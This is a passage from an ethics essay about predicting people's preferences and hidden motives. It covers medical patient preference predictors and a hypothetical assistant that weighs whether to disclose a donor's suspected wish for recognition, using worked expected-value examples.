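Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a crude rule on some of the same scenarios. It predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. The rule matched the surrogates even though it used no information about the individual patient, but these scenarios were easier than most.

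In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" based on large surveys that link treatment choices to facts such as age, sex and religion. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Schopp and colleagues built a first working version, which predicts only whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They trained three models on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people. All three predicted the participants' answers better than their partners did, with up to 70.6% accuracy.

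Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, want to go further and train a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records and past decisions. In a reply to their critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they cite the simulations that Park and colleagues built from interviews, and say that accuracy of around 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve. That comparison is misleading, because the 85% is measured relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, while the surrogates' 68% is the share of guesses that were correct. The simulations' share of correct guesses was 69.4%, on a survey of attitudes rather than medical choices.

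The predictors' scores also have the same weakness as those of Park's simulations. They measure how closely a prediction matches what people said, while they were well, that they would want, so they cannot reveal a motive that the patient would have denied.

The proposal for a personalised predictor does raise that possibility. It lists, as one data source, a series of choice experiments in which people trade one consideration against another, meant to reveal values they could not report if asked. Suppose such an experiment suggested that a man who always said money should play no part in his care would refuse treatment to spare his family the expense. His doctors would have Mara's problem, but with a patient who can't be shown the figures.

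In their 2026 reply to a critic, Earp and colleagues say the predictor should aim at the choice that best fits a patient's values rather than the choice he would actually make. Their example is a patient whose morbid fear of needles kept him from consenting to intravenous drugs while he was able to decide. They say doctors should not withhold the drugs on that ground, because the fear stopped him from acting on what he cared about. This is the endorsement standard or close to it.

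It works for needles because nearly everyone agrees that a fear of needles is an obstacle, just as nearly everyone agrees that overpaying for electricity is a mistake. But a patient might refuse a feeding tube because he hates the thought of depending on a machine. One doctor might call that a phobia and another his deepest conviction. To train a predictor to set aside irrational fears, someone has to decide which fears are irrational, and that decision is a normative assumption of the same kind as the one about Mara's wish for recognition.

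### Is a correct guess enough?

Critics of these predictors have argued that respecting a patient's autonomy requires more than a correct guess. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares the predictions with a puzzle from law. Many people think it would be wrong to hold a bus company liable for an accident merely because it owns most of the buses in town, even if that makes it the probable culprit. Sharadin concludes that anyone who finds such evidence troubling in court should also be troubled when a hospital chooses a woman's treatment because most women of her age and background would want it.

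A direct reply to this objection is to train the predictor on the individual's own record. That reply also supports Mara's model, which infers her motive from her own gifts. But an observer who inferred that she wants recognition because most people understate their vanity would be using naked statistics against her.

Other critics hold that a machine cannot appreciate the reasons behind a patient's preference. Earp and colleagues answer that nobody requires this of relatives. If a daughter correctly reports what her father said he wanted last month, doctors will act on it even if she has no idea why he wanted it. This is a fair point about reports, but a predictor may reach a conclusion the father never stated, which gives us more reason to ask what the conclusion is based on.

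The philosopher Jakob Mainz raised an objection that resembles Steiner's point about how people want to be modelled. Patients may care how others work out their preferences, and someone might hate a hospital inferring her preferences from her social media posts. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor voluntary and let people exclude sources of data. That answers the objection for patients who expressed a view while they could. For everyone else, the predictor would have to estimate whether the patient would have accepted its predictions.

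The objection that matters most for Mara is that a choice is more than evidence of a preference. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that written instructions for future care are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A woman who signs a refusal of resuscitation is making a decision, and a forecast that she would have refused does not carry the same weight, however accurate. Funer and Hempeler conclude that developers should put at least as much effort into helping people state their wishes in advance as into predicting them. Defenders of the predictor accept that a person's own statement ranks above a forecast, and they offer the predictor for cases where there is no such statement.

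A survey of German physicians, *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, connects the dispute with two ideas of autonomy. If autonomy means being informed, weighing the options and deciding, prediction does not support it. If it means that what happens to a person fits her preferences, a good prediction may help. An unconscious patient can have at most the second kind of autonomy. Mara can have both, so an assistant that acts on a forecast without asking her takes away her chance to decide, which a hospital's predictor does not take from an unconscious patient.

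How much a person's stated view should count may also depend on how they hold it. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) describes an argument by the philosopher Daniel Brudney about two patients who would both refuse a blood transfusion. One has been a devout Jehovah's Witness for many years. The other has just converted, is not particularly devout, and has belonged to several faiths before. Brudney thinks the answer to "What would he choose?" should nearly settle the matter for the first patient but count for much less for the second. He considers how well a patient's values fit together, how long they persist, how far the patient has affirmed them on reflection, and how committed he was to them.

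Mara's denial can be judged in the same way. If she has refused prizes for twenty years and once asked a school to take her name off a bench, "I don't care who knows" is a settled commitment, even if her giving falls short of it. If she said it only once, when the assistant asked, the assistant should defer to it less. This works better than always following her account, though a person can reflect for years and still have a flattering picture of herself.

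Rid and Wendler described three roles for a predictor. Doctors and relatives could use it to help them discuss the decision. They could treat it as a weak default, which they follow unless the surrogate objects, or as a strong default, which they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. For a motive that Mara denies, only the first role suits her while she can speak for herself. A weak default would mean booking the dinner unless she objects, and people let many things happen that they would not have chosen.

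Most people seem comfortable with predictors in a modest role. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) found in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* that 78.9% of 1,169 people would want one involved if a car accident left them unable to decide. That is little evidence that they would welcome a machine that contradicted them while they could still decide for themselves.

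### When telling does harm

Telling and asking came out best in the first table partly because the payoffs left out the risk of something going badly wrong. Suppose the figures might mortify Mara so much that she stopped giving altogether, with a payoff of 0. Asking then beats public thanks only if the chance of that is below about 13%, since 7.8 × 0.87 is roughly 6.8. The payoffs also do not count the loss to the hungry if she stopped giving.

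The harm can be worse when the motive concerns someone the person loves. A man visits his dying mother every day and says he does it out of love. An assistant notices that he stays longer when his brother is in town. Rivalry may well be part of his motive. Telling him now would spoil the last weeks he has with her and would change no decision he needs to make, so the assistant has no good reason to raise it.

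That suggests the assistant should disclose a motive it attributes to someone if the attribution would change what the assistant does, and can otherwise leave the matter alone. Keeping quiet about a motive that affects its actions would mean acting on something the person has never had a chance to dispute. If the assistant is unwilling to tell Mara about a motive, it should not pursue that motive on her behalf either. Forecasts are harder, but an assistant that suggests a public pledge because Mara will probably keep it can tell her that without calling it vanity.

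The wording matters because people readily accept what a machine suggests about them. Mara can check the statement "You gave to 8 of the 10 appeals that printed names and 3 of the 10 that didn't," whereas "You give for recognition" is one interpretation of it. The assistant can report the counts, mention that a forgotten appeal would look the same, and ask what she would like to happen next time. She can reply that she would like her name printed without confessing to anything, and her reply has the authority that Buchanan and Brock give to a choice, even though it leaves open why she gave last March.

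She may also prefer not to know. If the assistant asks her after it has something to report, the question itself reveals most of the finding, since "Would you like to hear what I have noticed about your giving?" is already alarming. The assistant should therefore ask when she first sets it up, before it has any findings, just as a patient can tell a doctor in advance how much she wants to know. It should not always follow her preference, though. If she were about to leave her job to run a charity, she would need to know that she loses interest when nobody thanks her.

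Other people's access to the stored attributions is a separate danger. A fundraiser would be interested to read that Mara craves recognition, and a lawyer contesting a will would be interested to read that a man resents his brother. The safest course is not to store the attribution when the assistant can work from the counts alone.

### Motives that affect other people

In the cases so far, a wrong guess mostly harms the person herself. When a motive she rejects could lead her to harm someone else, the assistant has a reason to take it seriously whether or not it is one of her values.

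Suppose a man asks his assistant to find his former wife's new address, saying he wants to send her some old photographs. Based on his messages over the past year, the assistant estimates a 10% probability that he wants to frighten her, which he would deny. If a harmless delivery has a value of 2 and a frightening visit has a value of −100, the expected value of finding the address is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 100 = −8.2. The assistant should decline, even though it estimates that his story is probably true. It can offer to pass the photographs on through a relative, which serves his stated purpose without accusing him of anything.

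As with Tom and his staff, limits on what the assistant will do to other people have to hold whether or not the user endorses the motive. A suspected motive only helps the assistant judge how likely the harm is.

A similar problem arises in medicine, because surrogates have motives too. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues suggest that when a relative's choice differs from the prediction, the relative could be prompted to explain why and to consider whether grief, money or their own preferences are influencing them. This might protect a patient whose son wants the hospital bills to stop. But the disagreement alone doesn't show that the relative is wrong, since predictors are wrong about as often as families are. A daughter who is told that her choice differs from the prediction may feel accused, and may give in even though she was right.

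The learner's account of a person's motives can be suspect too. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions as patients' surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of a predictor. Themes in the interviews included that surrogates should control how it is used and that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care. The same concern about self-interest applies to any value learner run by a company with something to sell. Similarly, a charity might benefit if its own assistant found that donors wanted gala dinners.

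### Stakes and second chances

The benefit of asking grows with the stakes of the decision, while the effort of asking stays about the same. If the payoffs in the first table were ten times as large, asking would remain best until it reduced the payoff by more than 10. If they were a hundredth as large, a reduction above 0.01 would be too much. An assistant that chooses background music can therefore play the sentimental songs that someone listens to but claims to dislike, without asking about her taste. But a video service makes thousands of small choices a year for each viewer, and these add up, so it would do better to ask once about the general policy than to treat every clip as too trivial to ask about.

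Reversible decisions allow another approach, which is to try something and watch. Suppose the assistant sets up private reminders for three months, which also tests the reminder reading. If Mara's anonymous gifts rise to match her named ones, the reminders should continue. If they don't, recognition matters to her under either of the other readings, and public thanks scores 10 under both. Assume that the trial settles the question. Counting recognition in full, a quarter of a year of reminders followed by the best act is worth:

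- Mixed motives: 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 10 = 9
- Reminder: 10
- Habit: 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 10 = 7.5

Trying reminders first has an expected value of 0.4 × 9 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 9.1, compared with 7.8 for asking at the start. If rejected motives count for nothing, the trial loses no value, because reminders were already the best act. An assistant that is unsure which standard is right can therefore begin with reminders.

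Starting with the trial is better than starting with a conversation, but the assistant still needs to talk to Mara. It should show her the record before switching from reminders to public thanks, because that switch would mean acting on a motive she denies. By then the record will include three months in which she had reminders, so her usual explanation, that she forgets, would be weaker. The assistant should also tell her at the start that it will look at how she responds to the reminders, so that the trial isn't a secret experiment on her.

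Suppose Mara asks for help with her will and is deciding whether to leave her savings to the food bank anonymously or pay for a new warehouse with her name over the door. Nobody can correct the choice after she dies, so the assistant should tell her about the pattern, even if it embarrasses her, and ask again some weeks later in case her first answer reflected a passing mood. If she falls ill before answering, the assistant should follow what she has already said or signed, and use the model's forecast only where she left no instruction. Similarly, a doctor has reason to prefer a treatment that can be stopped next week over one that cannot while the family is still looking for the patient's papers.
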